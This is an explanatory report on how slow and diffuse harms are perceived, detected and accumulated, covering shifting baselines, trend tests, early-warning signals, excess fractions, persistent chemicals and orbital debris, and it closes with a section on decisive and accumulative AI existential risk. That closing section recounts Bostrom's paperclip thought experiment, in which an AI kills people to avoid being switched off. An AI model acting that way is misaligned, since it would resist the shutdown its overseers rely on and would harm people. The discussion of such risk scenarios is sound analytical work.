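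*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that looked for this effect by comparing people of different ages or levels of experience. Of the studies' 77 measures of how people perceived their environment, 64 clearly pointed one way or the other. In 55 of those 64 (86%), older people had higher baselines than younger ones, meaning that they remembered a better environment or reported more change. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest.

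The review shows that the pattern is common, but not how strong it is, because it counted the direction of each result without regard to its size or statistical significance. Every study surveyed people of different ages at a single time instead of following the same people for years, so the differences could reflect something else about the generations. Older people may also misremember the past, although Soga and Gaston doubt that this explains much, because the environment was deteriorating in almost all the places studied. They also suspect that some researchers who found no difference between age groups never published their results.

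Historical archives provide evidence that does not depend on interviews. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia*, compared written Chinese records of droughts and floods between 1470 and 1900 with tree rings from the same region. The two agreed better when the researchers judged each year's tree-ring value against a moving window of 20 to 40 years instead of the whole period. This would be expected if chroniclers judged each drought against those they had lived through. But the agreement was weak to begin with, and the moving window improved it by at most about 20%. The tree rings also only roughly matched rainfall measured by modern instruments.

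People may adjust much faster than this in everyday conversation. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analysed 2.18 billion posts by Twitter users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, the study counted the posts about weather and compared the temperature with the local average for 1981–1990. It also examined how local temperatures had changed over the previous 15 years, and controlled for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users.

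Unusual temperatures prompted more posts, but the effect faded if those temperatures kept coming back. In the coldest quarter of the data, weeks colder than the 1981–1990 average stopped attracting extra comment after about five years. Users seemed to compare the weather with what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, and the most recent of those years mattered most.

To test whether people had stopped commenting because the temperatures no longer bothered them, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made the language more negative, and this effect did not fade even after five to ten years, so people were still bothered by temperatures they had stopped commenting on.

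The researchers then applied this moving baseline to projections of US temperatures under very high greenhouse gas emissions. The warming by 2100 was very large relative to a fixed 1981–2010 baseline. Relative to the moving baseline, a typical year was only slightly warmer than expected, and 26% of years were cooler than expected.

The study is strong evidence about what people mention but weaker evidence about what they believe, because someone can stop posting about warm winters and still accept that the climate is changing. The results for hot weather were less precise than those for cold weather, and the study did not cover storms, floods or fires, which may be harder to get used to. Mood on Twitter is also only a partial measure of harm.

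How a record presents a slow change also affects how large the change seems. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake. Half of the participants saw a graph of winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the graphs in pairs so that both had the same correlation with time. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the freezing record rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), gives the difference as 0.40 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

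Part of the explanation is that yes-or-no records lead more people to see a sudden change where there is none. In a second experiment with 398 people, 73% of those who saw a yes-or-no record thought it contained a point of unusual change, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The researchers had generated both kinds of record from a steady trend, so neither contained such a point. People who believed they had seen a sudden change also rated the effect of climate change higher.

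Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with records from five real lakes and found a similar gap, 7.76 against 6.71. They had picked the lakes with the strongest trends in freezing, which may have favoured the freezing graphs. Each participant also saw decades of data at once, whereas people living beside a lake see one winter at a time. An assessor could still use a yes-or-no record to draw attention to a slow change, but should show the measurements beside it so that readers don't mistake a steady trend for a sudden change.

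### How long it takes to detect a trend

Statistical tests avoid the errors of memory, but they need time. Suppose a scientist measures the level of a pollutant in a river once a year. The readings vary from year to year, and the typical size of that variation is the *standard deviation*. Suppose the pollutant's level is also rising by 0.05 standard deviations a year.

The scientist fits a straight line to the readings and tests whether its slope differs from zero. At the 5% level, the test will report a trend in 5% of records that don't have one. The scientist also wants 80% *power*, meaning that the test should find a trend of this size in 80% of records that do have it. If n is the number of yearly readings, and each reading's scatter is independent of the others, the uncertainty in the slope (its standard error, in standard deviations per year) is

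SE = √(12 / (n³ − n))

For the test to meet both requirements, the true slope must be about 2.80 times this standard error. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5% level, and 0.84, which comes from the 80% power. Setting 0.05 / SE equal to 2.80 gives

n³ − n = 12 × (2.80 / 0.05)² = 37,632

With 33 readings the left-hand side is 35,904, which is too small, and with 34 it is 39,270, which is enough, so the scientist needs about 34 years. By then the average level has risen by about 1.65 standard deviations, so a reading high enough to occur only one time in twenty at the start has become normal.

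Someone who compared each reading with the average from two to eight years earlier, as Twitter users seemed to judge the weather, would do much worse. That average is centred five years back, so the current level would always be only about a quarter of a standard deviation above it. In roughly four years out of ten, chance would push the reading below the average, and the pollutant would seem to be falling.

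A short record with no significant trend is therefore poor evidence that nothing is happening. The test has only about a 7% chance of detecting this trend after ten years, and about 25% after twenty. Reporting the range of slopes that fit the data is more informative. After ten years, that range extends about 0.22 standard deviations a year on either side of the estimate, so a trend several times steeper than the real one could still fit the data.

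The calculation becomes less favourable if the readings are correlated. A high reading often follows another high reading, for example because the pollutant stays in the riverbed, so each new year adds less information. If the correlation between one year's scatter and the next is φ, and it fades steadily over longer gaps, the required time grows by a factor of about

((1 + φ) / (1 − φ))^(1/3)

With φ = 0.5 the factor is 1.44, so the wait grows from 34 years to about 49. With φ = 0.8 it grows to about 71. The formula is an approximation for long records and slightly overstates the wait in these cases. With φ = 0.5, a scientist who ignored the correlation and used the ordinary test would find a "significant" trend in roughly a quarter of records that had none.

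If the scientist accepted more false alarms by using a 20% level instead of 5%, the wait would fall only from 34 years to 28. Keeping the 5% level but averaging the readings from eight rivers would cut it to 17 years, provided the rivers all had the same trend and their scatter was independent. In practice, nearby rivers share the same wet and dry years, so the gain would be smaller. A scientist who tests 200 pollutants at the 5% level should also expect about ten false alarms if none of them is rising.

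Yes-or-no records, which people find striking, also make small trends harder to detect. If the scientist recorded only whether each reading was above a fixed level in the middle of its range, the record would lose about a third of its information about a small trend, and detecting the trend would take about 39 years instead of 34. It is better to measure the full quantity and simplify it only when presenting the results.

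### Warning signs before a threshold

A straight-line test is also unsuited to a system that changes little for years and then changes abruptly. Some shallow lakes, for example, stay clear while fertiliser runs into them, then quickly turn murky and stay murky even if the runoff falls. Average water clarity may give little warning of the change.

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviewed a way to look for warnings in how a system fluctuates. The lake is like a ball in a bowl. Small disturbances, such as storms, push the ball up the side, and it rolls back. As the lake approaches its threshold, the bowl becomes shallower and the ball returns more slowly. Scientists call this slower recovery *critical slowing down*.

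A simple model shows what to measure. Let x be the distance from the lake's normal state, and let each new value be a fraction φ of the previous one plus a random disturbance:

xₜ₊₁ = φxₜ + disturbance

A lake that recovers quickly has a low φ, and as recovery slows, φ approaches 1. Successive readings then resemble each other more. Over time, the readings also spread over a wider range, because the effects of old disturbances remain when new ones arrive. The variance of x is the variance of the disturbances divided by 1 − φ². If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the disturbances get no stronger, the variance of x roughly quadruples. Scientists therefore look for rising correlation between successive readings and for rising variance.

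The method has worked in at least one large experiment. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2011) reports that researchers gradually added predatory fish to a small American lake and compared it with an undisturbed lake nearby. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. But the researchers knew they were pushing the lake towards a change, took frequent measurements and had a second lake for comparison. An assessor of a new technology may have none of these advantages.

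Scheffer and colleagues recognised that the signals could produce false alarms. Variance also rises if storms become stronger, and correlation rises if the weather changes more slowly, even with no threshold nearby. When real transitions are rare, most warnings can be wrong even if the signal is fairly accurate. Suppose 20 lakes out of 1,000 are approaching a threshold, and a test detects 80% of them but also falsely flags 10% of the others. It would flag 16 lakes correctly and 98 wrongly, so only about one warning in seven would be right.

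Historical examples can make early warning signals look more reliable than they are. *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) points out that researchers often test the signals on systems already known to have collapsed. In simulations, some systems collapse through bad luck without moving closer to a threshold. Records chosen because they end in such a collapse can still appear to contain a warning, since a run of bad luck resembles slow recovery. A fair test would also include systems that did not collapse.

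The signals can also fail to give warning of a transition. A single extreme drought can push a lake into a new state while it is still far from the threshold, and a rapid change in conditions can carry it past the threshold before scientists have collected enough readings. Yearly data are seldom adequate. If the correlation between successive readings rose from 0.5 to 0.7, and a scientist had 34 years of data from before the rise and 34 from after, the difference would be about as large as its standard error, too small to distinguish from chance. Lakes are easier to study because instruments can measure their oxygen every few minutes. Few social institutions produce such frequent data, and nobody has shown that most institutions have such a threshold.

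The signals are therefore more useful for deciding which systems to examine closely than for predicting when one will collapse. The absence of a signal is weak evidence of safety, because many kinds of collapse don't produce one.

### Estimating how much of a harm comes from one cause

Trends and warning signals do not identify causes. For diseases with several possible causes, epidemiologists usually start by comparing people exposed to a suspected cause with similar people who were not. The *relative risk* (RR) is the rate of disease in the exposed group divided by the rate in the unexposed group.

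Suppose 100,000 people drank water containing an industrial solvent, and 900 of them developed a kidney disease over the next ten years. Among 100,000 similar people with clean water, 600 developed it. The relative risk is 900 / 600, or 1.5. (The numbers are invented.) If the groups differed only in their water, about 600 of the exposed people would have become ill anyway, and the other 300 cases are excess. As a share of all cases among the exposed, the excess is

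(RR − 1) / RR = 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3

This share is the *excess fraction*. A third of 900 is 300, the same answer the subtraction gave. But nobody can tell which 300 cases the solvent caused, because the disease looks the same either way. The evidence for the harm exists only for the group as a whole. Timothy Morton discusses this kind of statistical causation in writing about hyperobjects.

This uncertainty depends on the relative risk. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, is so rare in people not exposed to asbestos that doctors can attribute most cases among asbestos workers to asbestos. The excess fraction is 95% at a relative risk of 20, and it exceeds one half only when the relative risk exceeds 2. A court that asked whether the solvent had "more likely than not" caused each patient's illness, and relied on the excess fraction alone, would therefore reject all 900 claims, even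 though the solvent caused at least 300 of the cases.

The solvent may also have harmed more than 300 people. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, distinguished the excess cases from all the cases in which the exposure played a part. Suppose a woman would have become ill in the ninth year with clean water, but the solvent made her ill in the third. She counts as one case either way, so she adds nothing to the excess, even though she lost six healthy years. If this happened to many people, the solvent could have contributed to far more than 300 of the illnesses, and the totals alone would not show it. For the same reason, the chance that the solvent harmed a particular patient could be higher than one in three.

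The estimate of 300 is also uncertain. Allowing only for chance, a 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 1.35 to 1.66, which corresponds to between 235 and 359 excess cases. Other differences between the groups could matter more. If the exposed people smoked more, and smoking alone would have raised their cases from 600 to 720, the solvent's relative risk would be 1.25 and the excess only 180. Studying more people would not correct that error. Investigators would have to measure smoking and adjust for it. They would be more confident in the result if heavier exposure led to more disease and other studies found the same pattern.

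A study can miss an effect entirely if it ends too soon. If the disease took twenty years to develop, a ten-year study that began with the first exposure would find a relative risk close to 1 and an excess fraction close to zero. Those figures would be correct for the ten years studied but would not include the harm that came later.

The most serious difficulty for many diffuse risks is finding people who were not exposed. Some persistent chemicals are present in nearly everyone's blood, and if most students used an AI assistant, there would be few comparable students who didn't. Investigators can compare heavily exposed people with lightly exposed people, but this misses any harm that light exposure does. They can also compare people before and after the exposure began, but other changes over the same years may explain any difference.

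Climate scientists have the same problem. There is no second Earth without greenhouse gas emissions, so they use models to simulate one. If an extreme heatwave has a yearly probability P₁ in the present climate and P₀ in the simulated climate without human influence, the share of the risk due to humans is 1 − P₀ / P₁. This is the excess fraction again, since P₁ / P₀ is the relative risk. *Human contribution to the European heatwave of 2003* (Stott, Stone and Allen, 2004) concluded that human influence had very probably at least doubled the risk of a summer as hot as that one, which puts the fraction at one half or more. The result relies on the model's ability to reproduce a climate that nobody can observe. Climate scientists can test their models against physics and a long record of past weather, but an assessor simulating a society without a particular technology would have much less to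 test the model against.

Fractions for different causes also don't have to add up to 100%. If a disease developed only in people exposed to both a solvent and a virus, removing either one would prevent every case. Each would have an excess fraction of 100%, so adding the two would count every patient twice.

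## Adding up small contributions

An assessor can sometimes combine the contributions to a cumulative risk by simply adding them. But releases from different decades can still be present at the same time, two substances together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, and an increase in the total can make it grow faster.

### How a stock builds up

Suppose a factory releases a chemical at a steady rate, and the chemical slowly breaks down. Let S be the stock (the number of tonnes in the environment), E the inflow (the tonnes released per year) and T the mean lifetime (the average number of years before a molecule breaks down). A fraction 1/T of the stock breaks down each year, so the stock changes at the rate

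dS/dt = E − S/T

At first the stock is small, little of it breaks down, and it grows by almost E each year. As it grows, more breaks down, until the losses equal the releases. The stock then stays at

S = E × T

If the factory releases 100 tonnes a year and the lifetime is 2 years, the stock settles at 200 tonnes. If the lifetime is 500 years, it settles at 50,000 tonnes, which is 250 times as much from the same releases. The table shows how the two stocks grow. (All the numbers are invented.)

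| Years of release | Stock if T = 2 years (tonnes) | Stock if T = 500 years (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 100 |
| 10 | 199 | 990 |
| 50 | 200 | 4,758 |
| 500 | 200 | 31,606 |
| Final level | 200 | 50,000 |

After one year the stocks of the two chemicals are similar, so an early measurement is a poor guide to how different they will become. The short-lived chemical takes about six years to come within 5% of its final level, and the long-lived one takes about 1,500 years.

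The lifetime, T, also determines how quickly the stock declines after the factory closes. The fraction left after t years is e^(−t/T). Less than 1% of the short-lived chemical remains after ten years. After a century, e^(−100/500), or 82%, of the long-lived one remains.

The equation assumes that the same fraction of the stock breaks down every year. Real chemicals move between air, water and soil, and break down faster in some of these than in others, so a single lifetime is only an average. The half-life, the time in which half of a stock disappears, is about 0.69 times the mean lifetime T. A mean lifetime of 500 years corresponds to a half-life of about 347 years.

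### Why people misjudge stocks

Suppose that after 50 years the factory halves its releases of the long-lived chemical to 50 tonnes a year. Only about 9.5 of the 4,758 tonnes accumulated by then break down each year, so the stock keeps growing by about 40 tonnes a year. The factory would have to cut its releases by about 90% just to hold the stock steady.

Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, tested whether highly educated adults understand how small contributions accumulate. They gave 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a problem about greenhouse gases. At the time, people were emitting these gases about twice as fast as natural processes removed them, so the amount in the atmosphere would keep rising, even if emissions fell, until they no longer exceeded removal. Most of the students believed that the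 amount could level off while emissions stayed above removal. Sterman and Booth Sweeney compared this to arguing that a bathtub filling faster than it drains will never overflow.

The students may have expected the stock to rise and fall with the inflow, so that lower emissions would mean less gas in the air. By the same reasoning, a smaller budget deficit would reduce a country's national debt, but any deficit adds to it.

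The participants came from one university, but they probably had more mathematical training than most people, so there is little reason to expect the public to do better. Sterman and Booth Sweeney also suggested that this misunderstanding might explain low support for climate policy better than impatience or doubts about the science. The experiment is weaker evidence for this explanation, because it tested what people understood, and people can oppose a policy for many other reasons.

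Waiting for clear evidence of harm before acting is reasonable if the harm would then stop quickly, but any long-lived stock persists after its source is shut off. If the factory's chemical turned out after 50 years to be dangerous and the factory closed at once, about 3,900 tonnes would still be in the environment a century later.

### Persistence as a reason for concern

In 2019 Cousins and others argued that high persistence alone is a reason for concern about a chemical, even without evidence that it is toxic. *Scientific concepts and methods for moving persistence assessments into the 21st century* calls this the "persistence-sufficient approach", under which high persistence would be enough for regulators to treat a chemical as a substance of very high concern.

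*Improving our understanding of the environmental persistence of chemicals* explains that regulators mostly judge environmental hazard by the combination of persistence, toxicity and *bioaccumulation* (the build-up of a substance in living things). The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, in effect requires data on all three for most substances that companies make or import in amounts above 10 tonnes a year. REACH also has a category for very persistent and very bioaccumulative substances, which requires no proof of toxicity. According to *Persistence Assessment of Chemicals*, persistence is a criterion in the Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on persistent organic pollutants, but the United Nations system for classifying and labelling chemicals has no criteria for it.

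Scheringer and Cousins (2026), in *Is Persistence a Hazard?*, argue that the usual division of risk assessment into toxicity and exposure leaves no proper place for persistence. Assessors treat toxicity as a property of the chemical and exposure as a result of how people use it, which they can control. They group persistence with exposure because it affects exposure. But persistence, like toxicity, comes from the structure of the molecule, so changing how people use the chemical won't alter it. Exposure to a chemical that breaks down quickly is high near the source and ends when the releases end, whereas a persistent chemical can reach people far from any source and long after production has stopped.

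They also argue that toxicity tends to be discovered late. Manufacturers and regulators initially considered PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, safe because they did little immediate harm, and their effects on brain development and hormones emerged much later. Something similar happened with PFAS, a large family of synthetic chemicals that includes many non-stick and waterproof coatings. In 2002 the drinking water guideline in West Virginia for one of them, PFOA, was 150 micrograms per litre. The later US national limit is 4 nanograms per litre, 37,500 times lower.

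These cases show that assessors can underestimate the risk from a persistent chemical for decades, but not how often they do. PCBs and PFAS are well known because they turned out to be harmful, and a harmless persistent chemical would not have become a famous example. The two PFOA figures also come from different authorities, so new knowledge of toxicity may not explain the whole difference.

The main objection is that persistence isn't harmful by itself. *The PFAS Conundrum*, a critique of the case for banning all PFAS, argues that calling a substance persistent describes its physical and chemical properties, not its toxicity, and notes that the body depends on iron's lasting properties to carry oxygen. It says that assessors must consider persistence together with bioaccumulation and toxicity, and that toxicity data exist for only a fraction of PFAS. Others make the same point about sand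 and water, which are also persistent.

Scheringer and Cousins reply that they are discussing organic chemicals other than polymers, which excludes sand. Nearly all such chemicals are toxic at some dose, and persistence makes people more likely to eventually receive that dose. Scheringer and Cousins accept that the concern is about persistence combined with harmful effects. The remaining disagreement is therefore mainly about what regulators should do when they don't yet know how toxic a persistent chemical is.

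The stock equation helps with part of this dispute. *Outside the Safe Operating Space of a New Planetary Boundary* argues that levels of a persistent chemical keep rising as long as emissions continue, and that they will very probably cause harm eventually. If emissions are constant, the stock does level off at E × T, but this is not very reassuring for a chemical with a lifetime of 500 years, because the stock would still be rising after many generations. The final level also depends on E, however. If the factory released one kilogram a year instead of 100 tonnes, the stock could never exceed half a tonne, and whether that is dangerous depends on how toxic the chemical is and where it collects.

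High persistence alone is weak evidence that a chemical will reach a harmful level, but much stronger evidence that nobody will be able to quickly undo any harm it does cause. This justifies asking for more evidence of safety before allowing large releases of a persistent chemical than of one that disappears in a few years.

There are also practical objections. *Persistence Assessment of Chemicals* notes that some products need chemicals that last, and durability is often the reason for using them. Tolls, who works for the manufacturer Henkel, warned in *Making persistence assessment work* (2022) that about 8,600 substances registered under REACH might need a persistence assessment, and questioned whether there were enough experts to do them. Henkel has an interest in how strictly the EU regulates chemicals, but a shortage of experts would be a problem regardless of who raised it. It would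 be a reason to start with the substances that companies release in the largest amounts, not to ignore persistence.

### Addition, synergy and antagonism

People come into contact with many chemicals at once, and the chemicals' effects may not add up. In an invented example, 10 people in every 100,000 develop a certain lung disease each year. The rate is 20 among people who breathe dust A at work and 30 among people who breathe dust B. A adds 10 cases and B adds 20, so if the effects are additive, people who breathe both dusts will have a rate of 40. A higher rate would show *synergy*, and a lower rate *antagonism*.

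Exposures can strengthen or weaken each other's effects. Smoking and asbestos together cause more lung cancer than the sum of what each causes alone. Ordinary alcohol, by contrast, can protect someone who has drunk methanol, because the two compete for the enzyme that turns methanol into more poisonous substances.

Whether an effect counts as synergy depends on the prediction an analyst compares it with. Suppose the rate is 10 among people who breathe neither dust, 20 among those who breathe only A, 30 among those who breathe only B, and 60 among those who breathe both. Adding the two increases to the original rate predicts 40, so an analyst who uses that prediction would report synergy. But A doubles the rate and B triples it, so an analyst who multiplies relative risks would predict 60 and report no interaction.

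The additive comparison is more useful for someone deciding how many illnesses to prevent. It shows that 20 of the 50 extra cases occur only because people breathe both dusts, so removing either dust would prevent all 20.

Researchers seldom have disease rates for every combination of exposures. Regulators often use a simpler method, in which they divide each exposure by its own safe level and add the results. If C is an exposure and L its safe level, then for three chemicals the *hazard index* is

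C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + C₃/L₃

If exposures to three chemicals are at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 of their safe levels, the index is 1.2, which is above the limit of 1 even though each chemical is well within its own limit. The fractions are added because chemicals that act on the body in the same way are in effect weaker or stronger versions of each other. Half the safe dose of one plus half the safe dose of another then amounts to one full safe dose.

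The sum can overstate the risk if the chemicals act in different ways. If the chemical at 0.4 damages the liver, the one at 0.5 the kidneys and the one at 0.3 the lungs, no organ receives more than half of its limit. Assessors therefore often calculate a separate index for each organ or type of harm. The sum can also be too low, because it leaves out any synergy and any chemicals that nobody measured.

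Another difficulty is that safe levels are set with different margins of caution. A regulator might take the highest dose that had no visible effect in animals and divide it by 100, or by 1,000 if the evidence is poor. Suppose the chemical at 0.4 of its safe level has a margin of 1,000, and the other two have margins of 100. As fractions of the doses that had no visible effect, the exposures are then 0.0004, 0.005 and 0.003. They add up to 0.0084, less than 1% of a dose with no visible effect. An index of 1.2 is therefore a reason to investigate further, and does not mean that anyone is 20% past the point of harm.

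The method also needs a safe level for every contribution. An assessor who wanted to combine the effects of several AI systems on students' writing would have no agreed safe level to divide by, so they could not calculate an index even with perfect data on use.

### How small probabilities accumulate

Probabilities accumulate as well as quantities. If the chance of a disaster in any one year is p, the chance of getting through that year without one is 1 − p. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one disaster is

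1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster gives a 9.5% chance of at least one over a century, and a 1% yearly chance gives 63%. Adding up the yearly chances gives 10% for the smaller risk, which is nearly right, but 100% for the larger one, which is much too high. The sum is the average number of disasters per century. At 1% a year that average is one, but some centuries have two or more disasters and others have none.

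A risk that seems negligible to someone in office for four years can thus be serious for a technology that people will use for generations. But the formula holds only if the probability stays the same each year and the years are independent, and both conditions often fail.

The yearly probability of a disaster may rise as a stock grows or as people use a technology more. If it starts at 0.1% and increases by 5% of its value every year, it reaches about 12.5% in the hundredth year. The chance of at least one disaster over the century is then 93%, compared with 9.5% if the yearly probability stays at 0.1%.

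If an assessor doesn't know the true yearly probability of a disaster, the years are not independent from the assessor's point of view. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be completely safe every year or to have a 2% yearly probability of causing a disaster. The average is 1% a year, but the chance of disaster within a century is 43%, not the 63% that independent years at 1% would give. Each year without a disaster is some evidence that the technology is safe. After 50 such years, the assessor should estimate the probability for the next year at about 0.5%.

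That reasoning is much weaker if the harm takes decades to appear or depends on a stock that is still growing.

The same formula applies to many users in one year, and dependence matters there too. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1% yearly chance of a serious software failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one hospital fails is 63%, and the chance that all of them fail together is practically zero. If all the hospitals use the same AI system and fail only when it fails, the chance of any failure drops to 1%, but a failure would affect all 100 at once. Both cases average one hospital failure a year, but in the second no hospital could take another's patients.

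### Orbital debris and runaway growth

In the stock equation, a constant inflow always leads to a stable level, but this may not hold if the stock produces more of itself. Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais described such a case in *Collision frequency of artificial satellites* (1978). Colliding satellites break into fragments, each of which makes further collisions more likely. Kessler and Cour-Palais compared the process to theories of how the asteroid belt grew, and predicted that a belt of debris would form around the Earth.

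A simplified model shows how this could run out of control. Let N be the number of objects in orbit. Launches and explosions add A objects a year, and drag from the thin upper atmosphere removes N/T. Collisions add kN², where k is a constant. The square appears because any object can hit any other. Five thousand objects form about 12.5 million pairs, and ten thousand form about 50 million, so doubling the number of objects quadruples the number of possible collisions. The number of objects therefore changes at the rate

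dN/dt = A − N/T + kN²

Suppose T is 50 years, k is one in a million and A is 75 objects a year. These values are illustrative, not estimates for any real orbit.

| Objects in orbit | Added by launches and explosions | Added by collisions | Removed by drag | Net change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 75 | 16 | 80 | +11 |
| 5,000 | 75 | 25 | 100 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 75 | 100 | 200 | −25 |
| 15,000 | 75 | 225 | 300 | 0 |
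| 16,000 | 75 | 256 | 320 | +11 |

If launches continue at the same rate, the number of objects in orbit settles at 5,000. If an accident raises it to 10,000, drag removes objects faster than launches and collisions add them, and the number slowly returns to 5,000. Above 15,000, launches and collisions together add objects faster than drag removes them, and the number grows without limit. Stopping all launches and explosions would reverse this growth if the number were still below 20,000. Above 20,000, collisions alone would keep it growing.

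The safety margin shrinks quickly as A increases. At 99 objects a year, the stable level is 9,000 and the threshold is 11,000, so an accident that added just over 2,000 fragments would start runaway growth. Above 100 a year, there is no stable level. This limit equals 1/(4kT²), so halving the time objects stay in orbit to 25 years would raise it from 100 to 400.

Runaway growth can also be very slow. If A were 101, the number of objects would grow by only about one a year when it was near 10,000, and would take some 3,000 years from the start to get out of control. To an observer with decades of data, the population would look stable. The model leads to catastrophe in the long run, but that does not mean the catastrophe is near.

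*The Kessler Syndrome*, by Kessler, Johnson and colleagues, makes a similar point about popular accounts of the theory. One animated television series described billions of fragments surrounding the Earth in a very short time and cutting it off from space. According to the paper, collisions at the density of objects then in orbit would take decades to change the amount of small debris significantly, though a badly planned expansion of satellites could speed this up.

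They also compared the 1978 predictions with what happened over the next three decades. Four accidental collisions between catalogued objects were known. Three produced seven catalogued fragments in total, and the fourth, between the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 in 2009, produced more than 1,500. The lowest of the 1978 predictions would have closely matched the number of collisions if Kessler and Cour-Palais had assumed objects with about 50% more collision area. This supports the theory, but four events are too few to test it precisely, and only the 2009 collision was of the kind that feeds a cascade.

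If the number of objects grows steadily, the yearly rate of collisions grows with the square of time and the total number of collisions with its cube, so twice the time would bring eight times as many collisions. On this basis, Kessler and colleagues put the chance of at least one more collision by 2012 at 63%. A 1% yearly risk over a century gives the same figure, because the average number of events is about one in both cases.

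A single equation treats a rocket body and a small fragment as identical, although a collision with a rocket body creates far more debris. *Extension of a Simple Mathematical Model for Orbital Debris Proliferation and Mitigation* (Lafleur, 2011) uses separate equations for intact satellites and fragments. At an altitude of 800 kilometres, an intact satellite stays in orbit for about 100 years when the sun is most active, but a typical fragment stays for little more than one, because it is light for its size. When the sun is quiet, the atmosphere is thinner and the satellite lasts more than 1,000 years. The term N/T is also inaccurate if launches come in bursts. Lafleur points out that if operators launched 1,000 satellites in the same year and each lasted 1,000 years, they would all come down together instead of one at a time.

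The collision term is better founded, because engineers can estimate it from physics. Lafleur treated satellites like molecules in a gas, with an average speed of 7.39 kilometres a second and a collision area of 14.9 square metres, in a region of 1.27 trillion cubic kilometres. For 5,000 satellites, this gives roughly one collision every 30 years. If each collision made about 700 fragments, collisions would add an average of about 25 fragments a year, as in the table. Most real debris is much smaller than a satellite, so this shows only that the illustrative value of k is not absurd. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate k for harms that might feed on each other in a society.

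Forecasts also depend on launch rates, which have risen sharply. Lafleur assumed about 31 new satellites a year in low Earth orbit (up to 2,000 kilometres), based on launches since 2001. In 2025, operators put more than 4,000 new satellites and other payloads into space, according to the European Space Agency's annual space environment report, ESA (2026).

According to the agency's model, about 54,000 objects larger than 10 centimetres were in orbit in August 2024, including roughly 9,300 active satellites, along with about 1.2 million objects between 1 and 10 centimetres and 130 million between 1 millimetre and 1 centimetre. The 54,000 figure is not comparable with the simplified model's threshold of 15,000, because the real objects occupy many altitudes, where orbital lifetimes range from months to many centuries, and some of the active satellites can steer away from a collision.

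ESA also simulated the next 200 years in low Earth orbit, running each scenario 100 times. In one scenario, nobody launches anything after 2025, and explosions of existing objects decline to zero over 18 years. The amount of debris still grows, as it does in the simplified model when there are more than 20,000 objects. In the other scenario, launches, explosions and the removal of old satellites continue on current trends, and the rate of collisions increases exponentially. At present, though, explosions and other break-ups produce more new debris than collisions do.

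The European Space Agency (ESA) calculates a risk index that adds up the risk from each object in orbit, based on its probability of a destructive collision and the danger the fragments would pose to working satellites. About 96% of the current total comes from inactive objects, mostly spent rocket bodies, so much of the risk comes from past launches. If current trends continue, the index after 200 years will be about four times the level ESA treats as sustainable.

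The agency derived that level from a scenario with the launch traffic of 2014, in which operators clear 90% of objects from low orbit within 25 years of the end of their missions. The agency acknowledges that any such target is subjective. The simulations start from the orbital population in January 2025, and the agency plans to update them later in 2026. Because the level is a chosen baseline rather than a physical threshold like the 15,000 in the simplified model, the factor of four does not show how close any orbit is to runaway growth.

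## Whether AI harms could add up to a catastrophe

Some researchers think that harms from AI could build up until they cause an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. They cannot calculate from physics how fast the harms would build up, as engineers can for orbital debris. An assessor therefore has to look at the causal steps they propose, the rates those steps would need, and whether any evidence could show them wrong.

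### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most writing about existential risk from AI has described a sudden disaster. In a thought experiment popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible kills everyone, because people might switch it off and their bodies contain material it can use. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the *decisive* view of existential risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or permanently limits what it can become. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote in 2020 that he understood a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", not as a combination of events that is bad in sum.

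Kasirzadeh's alternative, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, is *accumulative* existential risk, in which many smaller disruptions from AI build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Researchers usually call these disruptions ethical or social risks. They include misinformation, mass surveillance, insecure devices and job losses. The people who study them often have little contact with the people who study extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that his worries differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider existentially serious. Kasirzadeh argues that harms like the ones Gebru studies could be part of the path to a catastrophe.

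Ord's definition leaves more room for accumulative risk than the contrast suggests. The accumulative account also ends in a single event, the final collapse, and Ord could call that the decisive moment and treat the earlier harms as its causes. In *The Precipice*, he calls such causes *existential risk factors*, and Kasirzadeh notes that Ord described climate change as the sum of small effects from everyone's choices. The remaining disagreement is mostly about where to look for the danger. Someone who expects a decisive event will test the most capable AI systems, while someone who expects accumulation will also watch the power grids, banks and news media that ordinary AI systems affect.

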